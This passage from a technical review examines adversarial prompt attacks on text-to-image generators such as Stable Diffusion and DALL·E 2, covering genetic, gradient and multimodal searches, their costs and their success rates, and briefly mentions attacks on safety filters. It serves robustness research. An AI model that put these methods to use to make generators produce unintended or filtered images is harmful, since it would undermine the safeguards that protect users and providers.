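Higher-scoring sentences are only slightly more likely to become parents. The algorithm turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so a sentence that scores 0.8 is about 1.1 times (e^0.1) as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.7. Nearly all the selection therefore happens when the algorithm discards the lower-ranked sentences.

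Each new sentence mutates with a probability that starts at 0.8 and then changes from one generation to the next:

$$p_m=\alpha\,p_{m-1}+\frac{\beta}{|S_m-S_{m-1}|}$$

S_m is the best fitness in generation m, and α and β are constants. The last term is 10β if the best fitness has just changed by 0.10 and 100β if it has changed by only 0.01, so mutation becomes more frequent when progress stalls.

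The attacker deletes each word in turn and measures how much the fitness changes. Words with a larger effect are more likely to be mutated. A mutation can add a space inside the word, swap or delete letters, substitute a lookalike character, such as 1 for l, or replace the whole word with a related one. The algorithm searches for replacements related to the words in the target's caption, excluding the closest matches, and checks that each replacement is the same part of speech and fits the context.

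The choice of replacement words strongly affects RIATIG's success. In tests on DALL·E mini, a small open imitation of OpenAI's DALL·E, RIATIG succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the full set of these mutations and in none with random insertions, swaps and deletions instead. It succeeded in four when Liu and colleagues took the replacements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, instead of from Word2vec, which finds words used in similar contexts.

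### How often RIATIG succeeded

Liu and colleagues attacked six generators, none of them Stable Diffusion. For three older models, AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, they used gradients to find the important words. They treated DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and an unofficial version of Imagen as black boxes. OpenAI gave each DALL·E 2 account only 15 free credits, so the team ran the search on an open reimplementation and then tried the finished prompts on the real service.

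ViLT, a model that matches images with text, compared the generated image with the target's caption and 99 random ones. An attack counted as a success if the target's caption ranked first or, by a looser standard, in the top three.

| Generator | Right caption first | Right caption in top three |
|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DM-GAN | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DF-GAN | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
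| DALL·E mini | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DALL·E 2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Imagen | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model is a small sample, because an attack that works only three times out of four would succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Liu and colleagues ran 50 more attempts on each of two models, and the right caption came first in 45 for DALL·E mini and 42 for DF-GAN, so the high success rates are probably not due to chance.

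The result on DALL·E 2 also shows that a prompt found on one model can work on another. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for RIATIG's prompts on other generators. An attacker can therefore run the search on a free model and use the paid one only to test the result.

### What the queries cost

Zhuang and colleagues contrast their method with the 10,000 queries of Maus and colleagues' attack. That figure is the maximum number of prompts in Maus and colleagues' hardest task, where a run stops early after 3,000 prompts in a row without progress. Each prompt is used to generate five images, so the maximum is 50,000 runs of the generator, or 2.5 million passes through the denoising network at 25 denoising steps with guidance. The two easier tasks allow 5,000 prompts, or 25,000 images, and stop after 1,000 prompts in a row without progress.

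Liu and colleagues don't say how many generations they ran for RIATIG, so the number of images has to be estimated. Assuming 20 generations after the initial 300 sentences, the search needs 300 + 20 × 50 = 1,300 images without the deletion tests. If 40 of the 50 sentences in each generation mutate and each has ten words, the deletion tests add 400 images per generation, for a total of about 9,300. The published code makes these tests optional.

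The table converts these numbers into running times, assuming two seconds per image.

| Search | Images | Time at 2 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maus and colleagues, easier tasks, full budget | 25,000 | 13.9 hours |
| Maus and colleagues, hardest task, earliest stop | 15,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Maus and colleagues, hardest task, full budget | 50,000 | 27.8 hours |
| RIATIG, 20 generations, no deletion tests | 1,300 | 43 minutes |
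| RIATIG, 20 generations, with deletion tests | 9,300 | 5.2 hours |

Maus and colleagues report only 30 to 60 minutes per run on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The shortest possible run would need about 5,000 images, so if the reported time covers the image experiments, the processor produced at least 1.4 images per second. At 1.4 images per second, the full 50,000 would take about ten hours.

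In the hardest task, an attack allowed the full budget succeeds about one time in three, so each successful prompt could require up to about 150,000 images. To ban related tokens, Maus and colleagues also had to test every token in the vocabulary as a prompt. At five images per token, that would be almost 250,000 images, although the same images can be reused for every target class.

Query budgets of this size aren't unusual in attacks on classifiers. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a targeted attack that sees only the classifier's labels generally needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries. But generating an image takes dozens of passes through a network, while classifying one takes a single pass. Companies also often limit how many queries a user can make in a given time, which would slow even an attacker who could afford them. The attack that Li and colleagues designed for video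 generators uses 64 queries by default, though each one produces a whole video.

### What the scores can and can't detect

Scoring the image catches failures that embedding displacement would miss, but ResNet18 scores only the presence of the target. An image with an aircraft above an ocean may count as a success even though it still contains everything the original prompt asked for. ResNet18 also can't identify objects outside the ImageNet categories, because it divides all its probability among those categories.

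ResNet18 both guides the search and scores the results, as CLIP does in the tests of QF-Attack, so the success rates can't separate real successes from images that merely fool ResNet18. Thousands of attempts are likely to turn up even rare classifier errors.

RIATIG is better protected because it uses CLIP to guide the search and a different model, ViLT, to evaluate the result. However, the ViLT test is easy in another way, because the 99 other captions are random. A picture of any boat will probably match the boat caption best, even if the boat is the wrong colour or on dry land.

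CLIP's comparison of two images could also depend on features of the target image that are unrelated to its meaning, such as lighting. Liu and colleagues checked this by repeating the attack with ten target images that had the same meaning. On DALL·E mini, the right caption came first in 9.7 of 10 attempts on average, so the choice of target image made little difference.

Both attacks need a graded score. Maus and colleagues note that a yes-or-no result might give the search too little information, because nearly every early candidate would get a "no".

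### How the random seed misleads the search

A candidate's score depends on the seed as well as the prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) compared 1,024 seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.0 using FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones. The best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The seed also largely determined where an object appeared and how large it was, even when the adjectives in the prompt changed.

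Variation between seeds matters more in a search than in an ordinary evaluation, because a search has to judge each prompt on a handful of images. *VisualPrompter* (2025) found almost identical results with five different seeds, but it averaged them over more than a thousand prompts, so lucky and unlucky images cancelled out. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a prompt for SDXL can be reused with 50 to 200 seeds before new images become too similar to earlier ones, so five images show only part of what a prompt can produce.

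Picking the highest-scoring prompt makes the problem worse, because that prompt often just got a lucky seed. Suppose that 50 prompts are equally good and that the seed makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one image each, the highest score will be about 0.11 above the true value, on average. This will look like progress, and the algorithm will breed from prompts that were only lucky. Averaging five images per prompt, as Maus and colleagues do, reduces this error by more than half but requires five times as many images.

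Using the same seed for every candidate makes comparisons fairer, but the search may then find a prompt that works only with that seed. Guo and colleagues report that the generator's randomness often keeps greedy and genetic searches from converging. They instead use reinforcement learning and rate each prompt relative to others in the same group.

The finished prompts can still be reliable. Liu and colleagues ran each of RIATIG's prompts ten times on DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Imagen, and the right caption was always in the top three. An equivalent test of Maus and colleagues' attack would generate new images from each selected prompt, since reusing the five images that led to its selection would overstate its success.

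### Are these small changes?

The two easier tasks of Maus and colleagues have no original prompt, so there is no change to measure. Only the prefix task starts from an existing prompt, and they describe the addition of four tokens as small. But the added text, "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", has 28 characters, while the original prompt, "a picture of the ocean", has 22. The normalised Levenshtein similarity between the original and new prompts is about 0.43, far lower than for QF-Attack's five-character change.

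The added words also have their own meanings. Someone who read "wwii" and "pegasus" before "a picture of the ocean" might well expect a wartime aircraft. The ban on related tokens doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only tokens that produce the target on their own. For the class "ballplayer", the winning prefix included the word "players". In such cases the image may be a reasonable result for the changed prompt.

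A prefix also has a technical advantage over QF-Attack's suffix, because words at the start can change the vector for "ocean" itself.

RIATIG's objective doesn't keep the resulting prompt close to the starting sentence, and its constraint pushes the prompt away from the target's caption, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues require for video.

Some of RIATIG's prompts read differently from the captions they replace, such as "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r" for "a clock that is on the side of a tower". Others are little more than misspelled captions, such as "a tran is passing through a villa ge". A person would read that as a train passing through a village, so a generator that draws one is following the prompt correctly.

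The similarity scores don't separate prompts that are unrelated to the target from prompts that are only misspelled. Liu and colleagues use a language model to compare each prompt with the target's caption, and report scores of 0.23 to 0.27 for the three black-box generators. They label the column "semantic distance", but the numbers are similarities, so low values mean the texts appear unrelated. Typing errors can lower the score without making the sentence less clear to a person. They are also easy to spot, and the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly flagged 80% of the prompts.

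## Attacks that compute gradients through the whole generator

An attacker with full access to Stable Diffusion can use gradients to calculate how a change to the prompt would change the finished picture, instead of generating many pictures and comparing their scores. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduce Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), which uses gradients to find words that make a requested object disappear. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind RIATIG, introduce SAGE, which applies gradients to the random starting noise as well as to the prompt.

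### From the picture back to the prompt

The attacker generates a picture, scores it with an image classifier and works backwards with the chain rule, through the decoder and the denoising steps to the text encoder and the prompt. Every denoising step reads the text vectors, so every step adds a term to the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial c}$$

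L is the loss, c stands for the text vectors, N is the number of steps and z_t is the latent with t steps remaining. The last factor is the text's direct effect on a single step. The path from the loss back to the text is short through the final steps, so some of the gradient reaches the text even if it weakens along the longer paths.

The starting noise z_N enters only once, at the beginning, and its gradient has to pass through every step:

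$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_N}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}$$

If each step shrank the gradient by 20%, about 1/70,000 of it would be left after 50 steps. This vanishing gradient problem makes the noise much harder to attack than the prompt.

Memory is another obstacle, because the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every pass through the denoising network. When Liu and colleagues ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the starting noise for comparison, they had to use lower-precision numbers to fit it in one processor's 80 gigabytes of memory.

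### How ATM chooses words

ATM learns a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position it may change. To pick a word at random in proportion to these scores, it can add a particular kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each score and take the highest. But "take the highest" has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with a set of weights:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\omega_i+g_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\omega_j+g_j)/T\big)}$$

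Here ω_i is the learned score of word i, g_i is its noise and T is the temperature. Suppose three words have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and adding the noise gives 2.1, 2.5 and 0.8. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10, which blends the words. At 0.1, they are about 0.02, 0.98 and 0, which is almost entirely the second word. The text encoder receives the word vectors mixed in these proportions, so the gradient can reach the scores while the input stays close to a real prompt.

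ATM uses a mask to keep the class word intact. In "A photo of a silver salmon", it can add or replace other words but can't change "silver salmon". Without the mask, it could replace the salmon with something else, and an image without a salmon would then match the prompt.

The loss compares CLIP's score for the requested class, h_y, with its highest score for any other class:

$$\ell=\max\Big(0,\ h_y-\max_{i\neq y}h_i+\kappa\Big)$$

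Du and colleagues set the margin κ to 30. If the salmon scores 28 and the best other class scores 22, the loss is 36, and it reaches zero only when another class leads by 30. CLIP's class scores are normally its cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so a lead of 30 is practically out of reach. The search therefore keeps pushing long after the salmon has lost first place. (The paper's overall objective is written as maximising this loss, which would help the generator, but the algorithm correctly descends.)

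Two penalties keep the new prompt readable. One compares the chosen words with those a language model would predict next, and the other uses BERTScore, which measures how well the words of two texts match in meaning.

ATM generates one picture in each of its 100 search steps, then draws 100 prompts from the learned distribution and generates a picture from each to see which ones work. That makes 200 pictures for each original prompt. Working backwards through a network takes roughly twice as much computation as running it forwards, so the whole attack takes about as much computation as generating 400 pictures. The hardest task of Maus and colleagues took at least 15,000 pictures, though making a chosen object appear is harder than making one disappear.

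### How often ATM succeeds

The tests cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Each class has a short prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name, and a long description that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. An attack succeeds if CLIP assigns the picture to any class other than the requested one, and the success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by 1,000.

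| Prompts | Method | Success rate | CLIP similarity to original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random changes | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random changes | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 |

On short prompts, the gradients add only 12 percentage points to what random changes achieve. On long prompts the gap is 40 points, but ATM also moved those prompts further from the originals, so some of its advantage may come from making bigger changes.

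Du and colleagues don't specify how many of the 100 candidate prompts have to work for a class to count as a success. If one is enough, the test is lenient, because CLIP misclassifies between 16% and 23% of pictures from unaltered short prompts, depending on its version. They also repeated the evaluation with three classifiers, counting an attack as a failure if any of them recognised the class, and reported success rates of 91.1% and 81.8%. A stricter rule can't raise the success rate on the same pictures, so the second figure must be a typing error or come from new pictures.

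The classifier's top label is also a crude test when a picture shows two things. Many successful short prompts just add a second object, as in "a photo of a weasel and a elephant". If the generator draws both animals correctly but the elephant takes up most of the picture, CLIP may label the picture "elephant", and the attack counts as a success. Some of the long prompts also describe something new. ATM changed "a cornet musical instrument" to "a cornet keyboard", and a picture of a keyboard is a reasonable result for that prompt.

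Without the readability penalties, ATM's success rate on long prompts rose by about ten points to 91.3%, but the similarity to the original fell to 0.37. The success rate was 68.7% after 50 search steps and 81.2% after 100, but fell to 67.2% after 150, which Du and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Some of the prompts also worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, although the paper gives examples but no success rate. In a later retest by Xia and colleagues, ATM barely lowered the average CLIP score on short prompts and didn't lower it at all on long ones.

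### Why the objects disappear

Du and colleagues sorted the successful prompts into patterns and attributed the first to differences in how quickly objects are generated. A long description of a mountain ended in "steep slopes and a peak", and when ATM changed "peak" to "peafowl", a peafowl replaced the mountain in the picture. They measured speed by the structural similarity between the half-finished picture at each step and the final one. The peafowl took shape faster than the mountain. In their explanation, the faster object sets the outline of the picture and leaves no room for the slower one.

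They then encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and gave the generator both sets of vectors. The mountain still almost completely disappeared. The text encoder never processed the two words together, so it can't have confused them, and the mountain must have been lost during denoising. The evidence that speed is the cause is weaker. A test on 1,000 pictures showed that speeds vary between classes, but it didn't show that the faster object is usually the one that appears.

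The second pattern involves objects with similar coarse features. "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. Du and colleagues got a very similar picture by denoising for eight steps with the salmon prompt and then switching to "a photo of a feather". When they switched to "a magician" instead, no magician appeared, presumably because a person doesn't fit the shape of a fish. The resemblance can also be indirect, as with a howler monkey and a snake, where the snake resembles the tree trunk that tends to appear with the monkey.

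The third pattern involves words with several meanings. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat. A heat map linked the word "bat" to the baseball bat, so the generator had drawn the word's other meaning rather than ignored it. Many people would read the prompt the same way, so it's doubtful that this counts as a failure.

In the example, "ball" comes after "bat", so it can't change the vector for "bat". The baseball meaning of "bat" must come from the later vectors, including the end marker and padding, or from how the denoising network combines them.

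In their supplement, Du and colleagues report a fourth pattern, in which the effect of replacing a word depends on its position. In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear", which comes before "clogs", with the name of another object made that object appear instead, but using the same name to replace "Dutch", which comes after "clogs", still produced clogs. This is consistent with an encoder in which only earlier words can change a word's vector, but for some other objects the effect was reversed.

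### How SAGE searches

ATM starts from a prompt that works and tries to make it fail with changes that stay close to the original. SAGE instead looks for any sensible prompt that the generator fails on. For example, it starts with "A photo of a cat" and adds up to ten words. The language model LLaMA suggests at least 100 possible next words. SAGE then optimises a vector to make the cat disappear from the image while staying close to one of the suggestions, and adds the closest word to the prompt.

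SAGE optimises two vectors at a time but keeps only the first word, because a word such as "fighting" may do little damage alone yet make the prompt easier to break with the next word.

To attack the starting noise, SAGE adds a small change d to it. A shortcut gets around the vanishing gradient by also mixing the change into the latent 20 steps before the end:

$$z_{20}^{*}=0.9\,z_{20}+0.1\,d$$

The gradient can now take a path of only 20 steps. If each step weakens it by 20%, about 1.2% remains after 20 steps, and the factor of 0.1 reduces that to 0.12%. This is still roughly 80 times as much as would remain after all 50 steps. SAGE removes the shortcut after the search and generates the final picture normally. In a check on 256,000 pairs of pictures, the shortcut changed the classifier's top prediction in only 0.02% of pairs.

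The shortcut works best at an intermediate step. Gradients from the last few steps mostly altered the picture's style and left its outline alone, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that the outline forms early. Gradients from much earlier steps began to vanish.

### Avoiding false failures

Like the search of Maus and colleagues, SAGE could produce pictures that merely fool the classifier. Ordinary gradient descent on the noise, which has the same problem, appeared to succeed in 64.3% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but human judges confirmed a failure in only 12.5%.

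SAGE therefore adds up the outputs of several models, including an object detector and a classifier trained to withstand corrupted images. These can still all fail together when the style changes sharply, so Liu and colleagues trained another classifier on line drawings made from the edges in photographs, which makes it recognise a cat by its shape rather than the texture of its fur. In a test of 40 searches, adding this classifier raised the number of confirmed failures from 13 (32.5%) to 31 (77.5%).

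The human judges were seven students, three of whom rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. An average below 3 counted as a failure. The table shows the share of searches across 20 common objects that had a confirmed failure. DeepFloyd is an image generator that uses T5-XXL, a large language model, as its text encoder instead of CLIP.

| What SAGE changes | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
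|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| One added vector | 87.5% | 84.2% |
| Words in the prompt | 59.8% | 52.1% |

A search counted as successful if at least 10 of 100 pictures failed, which is a low threshold. Most of the prompts caused failures much more often than that. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the judges rejected an average of 67.5% of the pictures from successful prompts.

### Four kinds of failure

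The first kind consists of ordinary prompts that a person understands at once. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but replacing "and" with "fighting" left the cat out of 97% of the pictures. One reason is that a fighting fish is a real kind of fish, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew one. Version 1.5 didn't make the same mistake. Prompts for a cat "chasing" dogs failed 66% of the time, compared with 29% for a cat "playing with" dogs, so the verb matters even when the objects stay the same.

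In the second kind, certain starting noise produces distorted pictures. Nearby noise produces similar distortions, and so does the same noise with a different prompt. In the third kind, the picture looks natural and shows a suitable background, but the object is missing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the generator might draw such noise by chance. The values looked like ordinary random noise in 87.3% of the cases SAGE found, compared with 25% for plain gradient descent. But these tests measure only the values, not their arrangement. Sorting random noise from smallest to largest would leave its mean, variance and histogram unchanged, even though a random draw would almost never produce that order.

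Random sampling gives firmer evidence. With unaltered noise and the simplest prompt, pictures of five objects, including an umbrella and a car, failed 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE, an older generator. SAGE had picked these objects because they were fragile, so the rates for typical objects are probably lower. A later paper, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), supports the general point. It reports that a prompt with several elements often comes out right only in sparse regions of the noise.

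For the fourth kind, SAGE adds one artificial vector to "A photo of a cat", and the generator draws a car. The vector doesn't correspond to any word, so no one could type it into a prompt. The altered text has a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to "A photo of a cat" and 0.546 to "A photo of a car". An attacker who measured only how far the embedding moved would conclude that the prompt still meant a cat.

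### How much of this is the text encoder's fault?

Zhuang and colleagues trace the weakness of text-to-image models to the text encoder, and Xia and colleagues call the encoder's fragility the fundamental cause. SAGE's comparison of two generators partly supports this explanation. The table shows the share of pictures that human judges rejected for five types of difficult prompt.

| Difficulty in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (CLIP) | DeepFloyd (T5-XXL) |
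|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Linking nouns and verbs | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Linking nouns and adjectives | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| One word with very strong features | 73.3% | 38.6% |

CLIP encodes "a cat drawing a flower" as if it meant a drawing of a cat and a flower, an error that a better language model mostly avoids. But the two generators also differ in their denoising networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. Action prompts improved much less than the other categories. About a third of DeepFloyd's pictures for these prompts contained all the requested objects but distorted them, which suggests that the encoder had captured the request correctly and the rest of the model failed to render it.

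The encoder can't cause the failures that come from the starting noise, because it gives the same vectors for a prompt whatever the noise. The artificial vector may also bypass the encoder, since Liu and colleagues describe adding it to the encoder's output. They nevertheless suggest better training for CLIP as the remedy.

*Follow the Flow* (2025) tested more directly what the encoder had stored. For items missing from generated pictures, it used a technique called Patchscopes to turn the encoder's internal vectors back into descriptions. The descriptions were accurate in 67% of cases, so in those cases the fault probably lay in the diffusion model. In the other 33%, they were incomplete or wrong.

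Scarce training data may explain some failures in either part. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for failures without gradients by combining 758 objects with up to two attributes each. They found 247,430 combinations that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew correctly less than 80% of the time, and 162 of the objects failed even without an attribute. They link many of these failures to rarity in the training data, but caution that more data might not fix them. The search required 25 pictures for each of about 439,000 combinations, or 11 million in all.

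Changing the text encoder hasn't solved the problem in newer models, many of which use T5 alongside CLIP. *ORCA* (2026) argues that T5 preserves the relations between words, but in a form that the image side hasn't learned to use. If so, the fault lies in the connection between T5 and the image side. Detecting a risk in one part of the model also doesn't show that the repair belongs there. In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (2026) could tell common from rare combinations of objects and attributes using the text encoder alone, but adjusting the denoising network helped most in layers other than those where the risk was easiest to detect.

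The type of attack also affects which weakness it finds. QF-Attack and Xia and colleagues' method keep the edits that change the encoder's output most, so nearly every failure they find will begin in the encoder. ATM and SAGE keep the edits that spoil the picture, wherever in the model the damage happens. Their edits are mostly real words, which the encoder handles better than stray characters. The encoder may well be the main weakness when an attack adds five characters of gibberish, but have little to do with other failures, such as a mountain disappearing behind a peafowl.

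## Multimodal attacks: combining text and image features

Researchers use "multimodal" for two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker changes only the prompt but uses image features to choose the new words. In the other, the attacker changes the pixels of an image that the generator receives with the prompt, for example when a user asks it to edit a photograph.

*MMA-Diffusion* (2024) tests how well text-to-image models' safety measures withstand attacks. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) tests the robustness of these models' safety filters.

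Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced MMP-Attack in *Cheating Suffix*, later revised as *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*. The attack changes only the prompt, adding four tokens to make the generator draw a chosen object instead of the requested one. For example, when they added "wild blers rwby migrant" to "a photo of person", Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew a bird and no person.

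### Why aim at a picture?

An attacker who wants an image of a bird needs a target vector for the search. CLIP's vector for "a photo of bird" may be a poor target, because Yang and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for prompts group by sentence template, while its vectors for images group by subject. The vector for "A photo of a person" can therefore be closer to the one for "a photo of a bird" than to the one for "a person walking down the street".

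This makes a caption a poor target. The prompt "a photo of person" shares its template with "a photo of bird", so their vectors are similar before the attacker adds anything. A search that only raises this similarity may also select words that preserve the template. A picture has no template, so the attacker can make a prompt match it more closely only by bringing the prompt's meaning closer to what the picture shows.

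CLIP's training may explain the difference. It compares captions with images but never with each other, so it does not directly separate captions that share a template.

MMP-Attack uses both kinds of target:

$$\max_{s_a}\ \cos(v,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\cos(v,v_{\text{text}})$$

Here s_a is the suffix and v is the text vector of the original prompt with the suffix attached. CLIP's image encoder produces v_image from one reference picture of the target object, and its text encoder produces v_text from a caption, "a photo of" followed by the object's name. The weight λ sets how much the caption counts. This table compares two made-up suffixes.

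| | Similarity to picture | Similarity to caption | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| Suffix B | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

The search selects B, which matches the picture better, when λ is 0.1, but selects A when λ is 1. A may have scored well on the caption mostly because it kept the template.

Neither term includes the original object, so the attack never explicitly pushes the prompt away from "person". The object-swapping score of Shahgir and colleagues does so by subtracting the similarity to the original prompt. Here, the person has to disappear as a side effect of the move towards the bird.

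The objective also determines which text vector the search uses, which Zhuang and colleagues did not specify for QF-Attack. CLIP can compare a picture only with the summary vector, so v must be that vector. Stable Diffusion uses the full sequence instead, so the search could meet its objective without changing the generated picture.

### Following a gradient through real words

MMP-Attack adjusts four continuous vectors. Like the search of Maus and colleagues, it replaces each vector Z_i with ψ_j, the vector of the nearest permitted token, before every test. But MMP-Attack also needs a gradient, which the replacement blocks because a tiny change to Z_i usually leaves the nearest token unchanged.

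Straight-through estimation gets around this by ignoring the replacement when it computes the gradient:

$$\text{Proj}(Z_i)=Z_i+\text{sg}(\psi_j-Z_i)$$

The function sg returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. The two copies of Z_i cancel, so the encoder receives exactly ψ_j. Only the first Z_i contributes to the gradient, so the attack updates Z_i as if the encoder had received it directly.

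Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, Z_i is (0.6, 0.3), and the permitted tokens are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Z_i is 0.50 from the first token and 0.92 from the second, so the encoder receives (1, 0). If the gradient of the loss at (1, 0) is (2, −3) and the learning rate is 0.1, Z_i moves to (0.4, 0.6). The distances are now 0.85 and 0.57, so the encoder receives (0, 1) in the next step.

With a smaller learning rate, the token might stay the same for many steps, but Z_i would keep moving. Small updates in the same direction add up until the token changes.

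The gradient is only an approximation, and it is less accurate when Z_i is far from the token that replaces it, so the starting point of the search matters. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the target object appeared in 78.3% of the images when all four vectors started at the end marker, 82.0% when they started at random permitted tokens, and 87.2% when they started at the permitted token closest to the target's name. The end marker did worst because it isn't a permitted token, so the first replacement jumps to a distant token.

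The permitted tokens are whole English words, except for 20 tokens made up of the target's name and its closest neighbours by token vector. For "bird", the excluded tokens include "eagle" and "crow", but also "phone" and "knowledge", so closeness between token vectors is an unreliable guide to meaning.

The search takes 10,000 steps, or about six minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and generates no images. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the search uses roughly as much computation as generating 43 images. ATM's search uses about as much as generating 400, although it needs gradients from the whole generator.

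### How often the objects changed places

Yang and colleagues tested five objects: a car, a dog, a person, a bird and a knife. They paired each object, as the original, with each of the others as the target, which gives 20 ordered pairs. For each method, they found one suffix per pair and generated 100 images with it, for a total of 2,000 images. An attack on an image succeeded if an object detector found the target but not the original.

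The MMP-Attack paper compares its method with versions of QF-Attack and MMA-Diffusion adapted to the same task. These versions move the prompt's text vector towards the vector for "a photo of [target]" and do not use an image.

| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four random tokens | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Adapted QF-Attack, 5 characters | 13.0% | 1.1% |
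| Adapted QF-Attack, 32 characters | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| Adapted MMA-Diffusion | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 81.8% | 86.4% |

The rates in the first two rows are the same for both versions of Stable Diffusion, as are the other measures reported for them. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. The rates are so low that an error would make little difference to the comparison.

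The detector is a useful check because, unlike CLIP, it was not used in the search. Its separate results for the two objects show how attacks failed. On v1.4, the original object was missing from 92.0% of images and the target was present in 87.2%. Both conditions held in 81.8%, which implies that 10.2% of images contained neither object, 5.4% contained both and 2.6% contained only the original. Adapted QF-Attack with 32 characters produced the target in 27.4% of images, but the original remained in almost half of those.

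The retest is consistent with Zhuang and colleagues' results, because they tried to spoil a picture or remove an object, whereas the retest also required a particular replacement. Yang and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm 500 generations instead of 50, so it made 10,000 passes through the text encoder. They describe this as a fair match for MMP-Attack's 10,000 steps, but MMP-Attack also runs a backward pass through the encoder at each step, so it does about three times as much computation. The extra computation is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 67 percentage points.

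### What the picture adds

MMP-Attack differs from the adapted QF-Attack in using gradients, whole words and a picture. The adapted MMA-Diffusion is a closer comparison because it also follows gradients, but it aims only at the caption and takes about 12 minutes per pair, twice as long as MMP-Attack. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, its success rate was 29 percentage points higher than QF-Attack's and 39 points lower than MMP-Attack's. Gradients therefore seem to account for part of MMP-Attack's improvement over QF-Attack and the picture for much of the rest, although the two gradient searches also differ in other details.

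Adapted MMA-Diffusion had a 29.9% success rate on Stable Diffusion v2.1. This is close to the 26.4% that Shahgir and colleagues reached with another gradient-based, text-only attack, although the prompts and the definition of success were different.

Yang and colleagues also varied λ on v1.4, trying eight values from 0 to 1. At 0, the attack uses the picture alone, and very small values gave nearly the same success rate. The rate peaked at 0.1 and fell rapidly above that. The caption therefore helps a little, but giving it too much weight lowers the success rate.

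The best λ, 0.1, makes the picture look ten times as important as the caption, but the two similarities vary over different ranges. Text-image similarities mostly fall between about 0.2 and 0.3, a range of 0.1. If text-text similarities vary over a range of 0.5, the caption can change the total by 0.05 when λ is 0.1, half as much as the picture can, and by 0.5 when λ is 1, five times as much as the picture can. The sharp decline may simply reflect the caption outweighing the picture in the search.

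No version used the caption alone with MMP-Attack's own search method, which would be the cleanest test of what the picture adds. The v1.4 figure could also be slightly too favourable because λ was chosen on v1.4, the model used for the main results, but the same λ did even better on v2.1.

### Reusing a suffix

A suffix that Yang and colleagues found for one original object often worked on others. "Wild blers rwby migrant" also turned a car, a dog and a knife into a bird, although the search had used only "person". Across the 20 suffixes, the success rate on the other originals reached 99%. This makes sense because the objective describes only the target.

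Suffixes also transferred between versions of Stable Diffusion, even though v1.4 and v2.1 use different CLIP models. Suffixes made for v2.1 succeeded in 66.8% of images on v1.4, and suffixes made for v1.4 succeeded in 50.4% on v2.1. These rates are 15 and 36 points lower than the rates for suffixes made for the target model. They are still higher than those of the two text-only methods, even though those methods used the target model's encoder.

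The suffixes seem to rely largely on associations that the two CLIP models share. The models were trained on different collections of images and captions, but both must have learned roughly what "terrier" or "automotive" looks like. A suffix that exploited a quirk of one encoder would be unlikely to transfer so well.

Yang and colleagues also show two successful attacks on DALL·E 3, in which a person became a bird and a knife became a dog. They give no success rate, so the examples show only that transfer is possible. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts before it generates an image, so an awkward suffix may never reach the image model in its original form.

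### Does the suffix simply name the target?

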